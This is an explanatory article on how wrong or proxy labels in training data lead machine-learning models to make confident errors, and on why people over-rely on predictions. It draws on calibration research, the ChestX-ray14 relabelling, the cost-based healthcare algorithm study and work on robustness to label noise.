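# Treating machine-learning predictions as truth: how wrong labels produce confident errors and why people believe them

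## From a label to a prediction to a belief

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such programs now sort photographs, score loan applications, mark suspicious patches on medical scans and answer questions in prose. Each output is a prediction, which is an estimate of the right answer based on patterns in past examples. People often treat a prediction as a fact about the case. Much of the time this does no harm, because the prediction is right. But if the examples contained wrong answers, the program's output can repeat those mistakes and still appear certain, and the person reading it may have no way to tell.

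### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers. Suppose an animal charity wants to sort photographs into dogs, cats and foxes. Its staff collect 10,000 pictures and tag each one "dog", "cat" or "fox". That word is the label, and a person or program that assigns labels is an annotator. The developers set aside 2,000 pictures as a test set and use the other 8,000 to train the model, the adjustable mathematical function at the core of the program.

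For each photograph, the model computes one raw score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for fox and 0.1 for cat become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The class with the highest probability, here dog, is the prediction.

Training compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to narrow the gap. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. If the photograph above is labelled "dog", the penalty is about 0.4; if it is labelled "fox", the penalty is about 1.4, and the adjustment pushes the model towards "fox" for similar pictures. The calculation uses only the label, whether or not it matches the actual animal.

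The developers then run the model on the 2,000 photographs left out of training and count how often the prediction matches the label. With 1,900 matches, they report an accuracy of 95%. Because these photographs are new to the model, the test can distinguish a model that learned general patterns from one that memorised its training set. But the same people usually labelled both sets, following the same instructions.

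### What "ground truth" records

Practitioners use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct. Specialists in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, have used the term since the 1960s. In that field it can mean a measurement taken on site rather than an interpretation of an image taken from far away. In machine learning it covers almost any set of reference answers. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes one usage in which ground truth is whatever the labellers label, with no claim about an external reality.

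Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. Someone decided which sources to trust, which categories to offer and how to handle the awkward cases. Their clearest example is a widely used mushroom dataset with labels derived from a field guide. The guide listed the edibility of some species as unknown, and the dataset's creators classed these as "poisonous". This was a sensible precaution for people choosing mushrooms to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which species were unknown, so a model trained on it learns a "poisonous" class that mixes known toxicity with caution.

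Even direct measurement involves such choices. In a catalogue of new impact craters on Mars, a crater counted as "fresh" only if the image collection included a picture of the same spot from before the impact, so some fresh craters were probably recorded as not fresh. In another Martian case that Högberg and colleagues recount, researchers trained a classifier on 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained again, they got 92%. Neither figure is the "real" accuracy until someone decides which distinctions a landing rover needs.

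Labels can still be wrong. A dog labeled as a fox is mislabeled, however the annotators arrived at their categories. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies a useful model from survey research, in which an observed label equals a true value plus an error. Someone asked twice how much television they watched per day last week may answer two hours and then four when the truth is three. An annotator's label is the same kind of measurement. For some tasks, such as judging whether a remark is hateful, Chew and colleagues allow that the true value may differ from one annotator to the next. But an animal's species doesn't depend on the annotator, so a label that names a different species is wrong.

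A prediction estimates the recorded label, because training minimises a penalty measured against recorded labels. Imagine 100 photographs that the model cannot tell apart, of which annotators have labelled 70 "dog" and 30 "fox". The model minimises its average penalty by giving a probability of 0.7 to dog and 0.3 to fox, and it would do the same even if all 100 animals were dogs. Labels can be wrong because annotators rush, pictures are ambiguous, or the label is a proxy, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is, but the cause of the error does not change the calculation.

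### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. For a chatbot, the word also covers how certain the wording sounds, since most users never see a number. Softmax ensures that a model's probabilities for the possible answers are never negative and add up to one. As *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out, this does not guarantee that they match how often the model is right.

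This correspondence is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact condition: for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions with confidence p should be correct.

Take ten photographs for which a model predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.9. If nine of them show dogs, the model is calibrated on these cases. If only six do, it is overconfident. A second model might also get six of the ten right while displaying 60% each time. The two models are equally accurate, yet a user wondering whether to double-check the answers is much better off with the second. (Ten cases prove little, of course. A perfectly calibrated model would get exactly nine right in about 39% of such batches, and six or fewer in about 1%.)

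Researchers therefore pool thousands of predictions, group them by confidence, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model makes half its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and 60% of each half are correct. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. This average can mislead someone who acts only on the confident predictions, where the gap is 0.3.

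Overconfidence is common but not universal. Guo and colleagues found it in the image classifiers of their day, and for years many researchers considered it normal for neural networks, the type of model behind most current systems. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers tend to be right more often than their confidence implies on familiar kinds of pictures. On unfamiliar pictures, confidence rose relative to accuracy in both older and newer models.

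A more awkward problem with all these checks is that evaluators usually treat the test set's labels as ground truth, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) observes. Suppose a model predicts "fox" for ten photographs with a confidence of 0.9, and nine of the labels agree. Measured against the labels, the model is perfectly calibrated. But suppose the annotators mistook two Shiba Inus, which are small reddish dogs with pointed ears, for foxes, and those two are among the nine. Then the model is right only seven times in ten. Adjusting it to agree better with its annotators would not help, and the paper warns that this can even make calibration to the truth worse.

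Something similar happens when a majority vote settles a disagreement between annotators. If six out of ten people call a blurred animal a dog and four call it a fox, the record keeps only "dog". A model that answers "dog" with 0.95 confidence looks excellent against that record. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proposes comparing the model's confidence with the full spread of annotators' answers instead. By that measure the model is off by 0.35, because only 60% of the annotators chose "dog". The spread of answers still doesn't establish the animal's species, but it does preserve the annotators' disagreement.

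### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines what people do with predictions. Since the 1990s, researchers in this field have written about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the aid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this bias leads people both to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag.

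A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a one-way street despite a visible no-entry sign. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. Omission errors are harder to notice because the user has no advice to question and assumes that no warning means no problem.

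Over-trust is the belief that a system is more accurate than it is, as when someone thinks a weather app is right 95% of the time and the true figure is 75%. Over-reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output when it is wrong, for instance by leaving the umbrella at home on the day the app missed the rain. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still judges the adviser's advice to be the best option available. A person can also think highly of an adviser and still turn down a particular recommendation. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of research that measures the attitude and draws conclusions about the behaviour.

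Over-reliance is also harder to count than it looks, because a user who agrees with a wrong prediction may have already settled on that answer before seeing it, in which case the prediction did not mislead them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter test, counting over-reliance only when the user was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. This requires recording the user's own answer before showing the machine's, which few workplaces do.

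Appropriate reliance means following a system where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. This standard is demanding and not always fair. Suppose a clerk working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, an aid is right in 90, and nothing distinguishes the aid's ten mistakes from its successes. The clerk does best by following the aid every time. That policy still produces ten instances of over-reliance, so the count alone does not show that the clerk chose badly. Schemmer and colleagues accept that judging each case on its merits helps only if the errors have some pattern that a person could learn to spot. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter might ignore a reliable route planner and get stuck in traffic.

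### The path of an error

The charity's classifier can carry one mistake through all of these stages. Suppose annotators working quickly label most of the Shiba Inus as foxes. This is a systematic label error because it recurs on the same kind of animal, whereas random label errors follow no pattern and are inconsistent across similar pictures. The model can learn the systematic error as a rule that animals with reddish coats and pointed ears are foxes.

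The test does not reveal the rule, because the same annotators labelled the test photographs. Each Shiba Inu that the model labels as a fox counts as correct, and a model that recognised the breed would score lower. The classifier scores well, so the charity starts using it. One evening a resident sends in a picture of a stray, and the volunteer on duty sees "Fox, 97%" on the screen. The resident mentions that the animal has a collar, but the volunteer, who has never come across the breed, trusts the prediction and advises leaving the animal alone.

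Many wrong labels never get this far. A volunteer who knew dogs would have caught this one at the last moment, and a vet checking the test set could have caught it months earlier. Without such a check, the call goes into the charity's files as a fox sighting. When the developers gather new photographs to retrain the model, they take the label from the file. The label now looks like the judgement of the person who handled the case, although that person copied it from the model.

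## Where wrong labels come from

The charity's annotators mislabelled the Shiba Inus because they were working quickly and did not know the breed. Haste alone would have caused mostly random errors, but not knowing the breed caused a systematic one. The cause of wrong labels therefore matters as well as their number.

### Slips, unclear examples and vague instructions

The simplest cause is a slip, where the annotator knows the answer but records something else, perhaps because they are tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone who marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false another. Having a second person label the same example usually exposes a slip, because two people rarely slip on the same one.

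Other examples are hard for everyone to label. Chew and colleagues cite the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could grammatically mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. A blurred photograph of a distant animal is also ambiguous. Careful annotators may still label such examples differently, and more care will not help if the photograph doesn't show enough detail to identify the animal.

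Vague instructions can spoil labels even when the annotators are experts. Stanford researchers built MURA, a set of 40,561 X-ray images of hands, elbows, shoulders and other parts of the arm, using labels from hospital radiologists, who marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual reports. Each radiologist had to decide what the two words meant. Oakden-Rayner (2022), a radiologist, re-read 714 of the studies and found that 92% of those with fractures were labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease, joint wear that is common with age. Members of the Stanford team suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean "normal for age". The dataset does not include patients' ages, so Oakden-Rayner could not test this explanation.

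Writing good labeling instructions takes some work. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a running example of a scheme for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. The scheme defines three levels and gives a sample answer for each. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, a goal that names the day and mentions reading "all the materials" scores 1, and one that specifies the five assigned articles scores 2. In a pilot, four annotators reached an agreement above 0.85, where 1 is perfect, probably in part because they had PhD-level expertise.

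Finally, annotators can share a misconception. Chew and colleagues imagine an annotator without medical knowledge who labels the same true claim twice, that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, and marks it false both times. If one annotator in ten has this misconception, the other nine will outvote the mistake, but if a project hires only people who have it, every copy of the label will be wrong and nothing in the records will look unusual.

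### Splitting a label into its parts

The 2026 framework of Chew and colleagues puts these causes into one equation by splitting the error in a label into three parts:

observed label = true label + item + annotator + context

The item part covers what makes an example hard for everybody. The annotator part covers a person's lasting traits, such as expertise, carelessness or a habit of favouring one answer. The context part covers what changes between sessions, such as fatigue or a noisy room.

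Labels such as "fox" are not numbers, so effects such as an annotator's tiredness are added on a numerical scale, the log-odds of a correct label. This is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose a typical annotator has log-odds of 2.2 on a typical photograph, or a 90% chance of labelling it correctly. A careless annotator's log-odds are 1.0 lower, which gives a 77% chance. A blurred photograph lowers everyone's log-odds by 2.0, which leaves the typical annotator at 55% and the careless one at 31%. Carelessness therefore lowers the chance of a correct label by 13 percentage points on the typical photograph and 24 on the blurred one.

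Chew and colleagues tried the framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained why. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. Error rates varied most between items, less between annotators and least between the two rounds. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, which means an error rate of roughly 35% rather than 6% for a typical annotator. Sentence length and shared vocabulary made almost no difference. The result for ambiguity is partly circular because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, and items that annotators disagree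 on will have more labels that differ from the consensus.

The three parts differ in how much of their error is random and how much is systematic. Errors of context are mostly random, so extra labels help. If five annotators each mislabel 20% of yes-or-no examples independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. An annotator's lasting habit is systematic within that person's own work. It becomes a pattern in the dataset if the same person labels all the foxes, but it largely averages out if hundreds of people with different habits share the job. Item errors can be random or systematic, since annotators disagree about a blurred animal but can all give a Shiba Inu the same wrong label.

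The equation has no separate term for a misconception that every annotator holds. The resulting error would fall under the item part if labels were compared with the truth, but it would not count as an error if they were compared with the consensus, as in the first VariErr analysis.

### Labels mined from text: ChestX-ray14

Paying radiologists to label 100,000 X-rays is expensive, but hospitals already hold a written report on most of them. In 2017 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health used such reports to build ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program searched the reports for words associated with particular findings and turned the matches into labels. The labels covered eight findings at first and 14 later that year.

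A word search can mislabel reports because radiologists often mention a condition in order to rule it out. A report that reads "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make it collapse) still contains the word. *NegBio* (2017) describes a tool that detects such negations, along with expressions of doubt, and measures how much they matter. On OpenI, a public collection of annotated reports, a search that ignored negation had a precision of 13.8%, meaning that about six in seven of the findings it extracted were false. A basic negation filter raised precision to 77.2%, and the new tool reached 89.8%.

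The ChestX-ray14 images had no reference answers. *ChestX-ray8* (2017), the paper on the dataset's original eight-finding version, therefore tested the labeling method on 2,435 OpenI reports that human annotators had already tagged. Precision was 0.90, and recall, the share of tagged findings that the method caught, was 0.91. These are good results for reading reports, but the test only compares the method's reading of a report with a person's, so it cannot detect a finding that was visible in the X-ray and missing from the text.

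For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner viewed 50 images from each class, including "normal", and checked only whether each image matched its label. A lenient rule accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter rule was closer to ordinary clinical practice. The table gives the percentage of labels that were correct under each rule, beside the original team's figure from the OpenI reports.

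| Label | Original check, against reports | Re-reading of images, lenient | Re-reading of images, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | no figure | 14% | 10% |

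The emphysema labels were often wrong because the word refers to two conditions. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease, whereas subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the "emphysema" images that Oakden-Rayner examined showed the latter. The program matched the word correctly but labeled the wrong condition. This error is systematic, and a model trained on these labels would mostly see examples of a different condition.

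Pneumothorax has the best score in the table, but in 80% of the correctly labelled cases, the patient already had a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The label was correct for the patient, but the lung often no longer looked collapsed, and the drain was the most visible sign in the image. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the reports. Radiologists write for a colleague who knows the patient, so they may omit a finding that is irrelevant or already known, and some reports contain little more than a note that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Better software for reading the reports cannot recover findings that radiologists left out.

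The re-reading has limits too. One person did it, using images with far fewer shades of grey than the originals. With 50 images per class, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The re-reading also checked only the findings that the labels claimed, so it gives no rate for missed findings. Radiologists also disagree with one another about chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner cites another team that made its own visual labels for part of the set and scored the original labels and individual radiologists against them. It used the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The original labels scored 0.288, and individual radiologists scored only 0.35 to 0.44.

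In December 2019 a Google team released corrected labels for 4,374 of the images, about 4% of the set, covering four findings. Steiner and Shetty (2019) explain in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* that three radiologists reviewed each image and settled their disagreements in an anonymous online discussion. The same project still used text-mined labels for over 560,000 training images from another source, because labelling so many by hand was impractical. Two other large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, also took their labels from reports, although Oakden-Rayner notes that CheXpert came with a small test set that radiologists labelled by eye.

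### Proxy labels: cost in place of illness

A proxy label can be wrong for its purpose even when every entry in the record is accurate. The best-known case comes from American healthcare, where health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so commercial software scores patients to find those with the greatest need. By industry estimates in the late 2010s, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

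In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used software product. Outside researchers seldom see how such software works, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the label it was built to predict. The software used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year.

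The sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the system prompted their doctors to consider enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

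In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software's label was cost, and its predictions of cost were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including lower trust in doctors and barriers that affect even insured patients, such as transport and time off work. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted spending accurately had to underestimate the needs of Black patients, because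 less was spent on them at the same level of illness.

The researchers then trained three models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% by the total-cost model, 21.0% by the avoidable-cost model, and 26.7% by the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-spending patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model's top group.

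Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients in each score band whom the chronic-conditions model ranked sickest would have given 26.9%.

When the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on stored data, and in 2019 the two sides were still planning to build the improvement into a later version. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded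 the study, the researchers also offered to help remove bias from other healthcare algorithms for free.

Cost was a defensible choice of label. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, insurers record costs carefully, and sicker patients do cost more on average. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that the industry commonly judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, is also an imperfect measure of need because it depends on doctors having diagnosed those conditions, and people who struggle to get care may also miss out on diagnoses. If so, the study's count understates the gap, which is one reason the laboratory results are valuable. The same problem arises in other fields. A hiring model may learn from supervisors' ratings rather than ability, and a policing model may learn from recorded crime rather than all crime committed.

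### What agreement between annotators shows

Dataset builders often check label quality by giving the same examples to two or more annotators and counting how often their answers match. Low agreement is a reliable sign of labeling errors. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them must be wrong, so if they differ on 20% of examples, their average error rate is at least 10%.

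High agreement is harder to interpret because some of it may be due to chance. Two annotators who each mark a random 95% of X-rays as "normal" will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. These two annotators would score about zero.

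Kappa cannot correct for mistakes that annotators share. Two annotators might each be right on 90% of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 answers, one of which is wrong. If they share a misconception and err on the same questions, they agree on all 100 answers, ten of which are wrong. The second pair looks much more reliable, even though it leaves ten times as many errors that nobody will question.

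Trained specialists can miss the same finding. In the Google project, individual radiologists read X-rays separately from the panel that set the reference labels. Steiner and Shetty show one image with a pneumothorax that these readers missed and the panel found. They add that discussion often saved difficult findings that only one panel member had noticed at first. A majority vote among the three would have discarded those findings.

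Chew and colleagues warn that annotators may agree because they learned from the same guidelines or use the same shortcut, such as assuming that two sentences with many words in common mean the same thing. Clear instructions raise agreement even when the instructions are wrong. If the charity told its staff that every reddish animal with pointed ears is a fox, they would all label the Shiba Inus as foxes. The charity would need evidence from outside the group, such as word from the dog's owner, to find that error.

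### When an example has no single right answer

For some tasks, such as judging hateful remarks, the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. Researchers who study this "human label variation" argue that treating every disagreement as an error destroys information. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator consistently finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another consistently does not. Neither has made a careless mistake or misunderstood the task, but a majority vote among a larger group would record one view as the truth and discard the other.

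To allow for this, Chew and colleagues extend their framework so that each annotator can have a personal true label, which combines the item's shared meaning with that person's stable way of reading it. Annotators can still make errors by failing to record what they think. In a second analysis of the VariErr data, the researchers therefore counted a label as an error only if the annotator rejected it on review two months later. The differences between items almost vanished, and the differences between annotators became much larger. Annotators tended to stand by their original labels on ambiguous items, rejecting them somewhat less often than on clear ones. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in this dataset reflects real differences in interpretation.

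That conclusion rests on four annotators and one task, and annotators can consistently give the same wrong answer. A volunteer who mistakes a Shiba Inu for a fox will probably do so again two months later. Similarly, Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable groups among annotators might consist of experts and novices rather than people with equally valid views.

The argument is strongest where the label depends on a person's judgement, as with offensiveness. It is much weaker for diagnosing a collapsed lung from an X-ray, because the lung has either collapsed or not, whatever the radiologists think. Their disagreement is still useful, since it shows which images need review by a panel, a better scan or a check against the patient's later records.

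## How training turns wrong labels into confident errors

A wrong label affects a model only through the penalty that training reduces. That penalty explains why a model trained on a dataset with thousands of scattered mistakes can still be accurate, while 80 mistakes about one breed of dog can make a model misidentify that breed with high confidence.

### Why the output matches the labels

Suppose a group of photographs are so alike that a model cannot tell them apart, and call this input x. Each photograph is labeled with one of K classes. Let q(k) = P(label = k | x) be the share of these photographs labeled k. Let p(k) be the probability that the model assigns to class k, and let z(k) be the raw score that softmax converts into p(k).

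The penalty for a photograph labelled k is −log p(k), and a share q(k) of the photographs carry that label. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is therefore

L = −[q(1) log p(1) + q(2) log p(2) + … + q(K) log p(K)]

Training moves each raw score in the direction that lowers L. A small increase in z(k) raises log p(k) at the rate 1 − p(k). It also lowers the log-probability of every other class at the rate p(k), because softmax keeps the total at one. Weighting these changes by the label frequencies gives the slope of L with respect to z(k):

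slope = −q(k) × [1 − p(k)] + [1 − q(k)] × p(k) = p(k) − q(k)

Training lowers a class's score when the model gives that class more probability than its share of the labels, because the slope is then positive, and raises the score when the model gives it less. The adjustments stop only when p(k) = q(k) for every class, and L has no other minimum. The ideal output is therefore P(label | x), the distribution of labels for that input. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression for the slope for a single photograph, where q(k) is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all the others.

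In the earlier example of 70 "dog" labels and 30 "fox" labels, the average penalty is 0.69 if the model gives dog a probability of 0.5. The average falls to its minimum of 0.61 at a probability of 0.7. It then rises to 0.76 at 0.9, because each "fox" label adds a large penalty, and to 1.39 at 0.99.

The true classes do not appear in these formulas and affect q(k) only through the annotators' labels. If t(i) is the probability that the animal's true class is i, then q(k) is the sum, over all classes i, of t(i) multiplied by the probability that an annotator labels an animal of class i as k. Training uses only this sum, so it cannot distinguish real foxes from dogs mislabelled as foxes.

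This result assumes unlimited examples and a model flexible enough to produce any set of probabilities. A real network trains on a finite dataset and often ends up more confident than the formula implies, partly because it can memorise individual photographs.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose the charity extends its classifier to ten animals, including coyotes, and a software fault replaces 40% of the labels with one of the other nine classes, chosen at random each time. Among clear photographs of dogs, 60% are still labeled "dog", and each of the other classes gets about 4.4%. A model that matches these frequencies answers "dog" for these photographs with 60% confidence, so it is underconfident, because that answer is right every time.

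Now suppose the software works, but some photographs show a lean grey dog that looks much like a coyote, and nine in ten annotators label it "coyote". The model predicts "coyote" with a confidence of 0.9. That confidence is perfectly calibrated to the labels, but the prediction is wrong for every one of these dogs. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

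The total number of mistakes is a poor predictor of this. If the coyote-like dogs make up 1% of the photographs and every other label is correct, 0.9% of the labels in the second dataset are wrong, compared with 40% in the first.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same danger in datasets that software extracts from scientific papers. If the software misreads a unit the same way in every paper, the wrong values can become the majority, and no purely statistical check can then distinguish them from correct values.

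### How much random error a model can absorb

Random errors can change a model's best answer, but only at very high rates. Let α be the chance that a label is wrong, and suppose that every wrong class is equally likely. Researchers call this symmetric noise. The true class keeps a share 1 − α of the labels, and each of the other classes gets α/(K − 1). The true class stays in the lead as long as

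1 − α > α/(K − 1), which simplifies to α < (K − 1)/K

With two classes the threshold is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. If 89% of the labels in the ten-class case are wrong, the true class still has 11% of the labels and each of the other nine has about 9.9%.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that this threshold also holds when the photographs themselves are ambiguous. Symmetric noise turns each true probability t(k) into

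q(k) = α/(K − 1) + [1 − α − α/(K − 1)] × t(k)

Below the threshold, the quantity in square brackets is positive, so the class with the highest true probability also has the highest label frequency. For ten classes and 40% noise, a photograph with a true probability of 0.70 for dog and 0.30 for fox gets label frequencies of 0.43 and 0.21, so dog is still the most frequent label. The proof applies to networks whose outputs approach the label frequencies as the number of examples grows without limit. Such a network approaches the lowest error rate achievable from the photographs, even if nobody corrects the labels. The theorem does not specify how many examples this takes.

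An earlier experiment had come very close to the limit. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by luck, so at the highest setting about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 for pure chance. The error rate was 89.1%, just under the 90% threshold. Their best network still identified 91% of the digits in a clean test set. (A model that matched the label frequencies exactly would give the right digit a probability of only 0.109 and each wrong one 0.099.)

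Networks trained with ten random labels for every clean one reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, networks trained with five random labels for every clean one reached 70%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses. Larger networks were generally less affected by the random labels than smaller ones.

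A model can learn from mostly random labels because their effects on it mostly cancel, which leaves a small net push towards the right answer. This takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with ten random labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean examples, or 22,000 examples in all. With 50 random labels for each clean one, they needed 10,000 clean examples, or 510,000 in all.

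### What the robustness results cover

The strongest case for deep learning's robustness to label noise is that a network can learn the right answers from data in which most labels are wrong, without anyone finding or correcting the mistakes. A proof and experiments on several datasets support this. The errors need not be uniform. When Rolnick and colleagues biased the wrong labels towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. On this view, a developer with a limited budget may do better to collect more cheap labels than to check the existing ones.

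The claim holds for the errors that Rolnick and colleagues studied. In their experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so an untidy 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a neat one. But human annotators tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of image, and for those images the wrong label can be the most frequent.

Suppose the charity's dataset of 10,000 photographs includes 4,000 dogs, of which 100 are Shiba Inus, and the annotators labelled 80 of the 100 as foxes. These mistakes affect 2% of the dog photographs and 0.8% of the whole dataset. If the 80 mistakes had been spread randomly across the dogs, about two Shiba Inus would have had wrong labels, and the model would have learned to call the breed a dog. But because all 80 are photographs of Shiba Inus, "fox" is the most common label for the breed.

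Labelling errors that favour one class can also change the model's answer on unclear photographs. Suppose annotators label 30% of dogs as foxes and 10% of foxes as dogs. The model will still classify clear pictures of dogs correctly, since 70% of them are labelled "dog". But if a blurred picture is 55% likely to show a dog and 45% likely to show a fox, only 43% of the labels on such pictures will be "dog", and the model will answer "fox". According to a 1992 formula that Priebe and colleagues cite, labelling error rates of 10% and 30% in a two-class task make the model's eventual error rate double the lowest achievable one.

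RVL-CDIP, a dataset that many researchers use, contains 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from the files of American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had every page reviewed by hand over roughly two years and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 "letters" that received a corrected label, 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 corrected "invoices", 87% belonged under "budget".

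Some of the pages are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". They belong to none of the 16 categories, but 375 of the 494 pages containing the phrase "image not available" are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels and tested each one on the 54 placeholders in the test set. All 45 predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages, including 11 that had another label. Larson and Leach also report that models trained on this dataset learn its mistaken conventions and assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

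Similar results come from medical imaging. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) describes networks trained to trace the outlines of structures in ultrasound images of the heart. The researchers deliberately damaged some of the training outlines. The standard network stayed fairly accurate when the type of damage varied at random, but it lost more accuracy when the damage was systematic.

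### Early learning and memorisation

A large network can also fit a wrong label that follows no pattern, by using details unique to one photograph. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early work showing that standard networks could memorise an entire dataset with randomly assigned labels. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues reported that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and memorise the contradictory labels later.

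Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after randomly flipping 40% of the training labels. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs. Later, it predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

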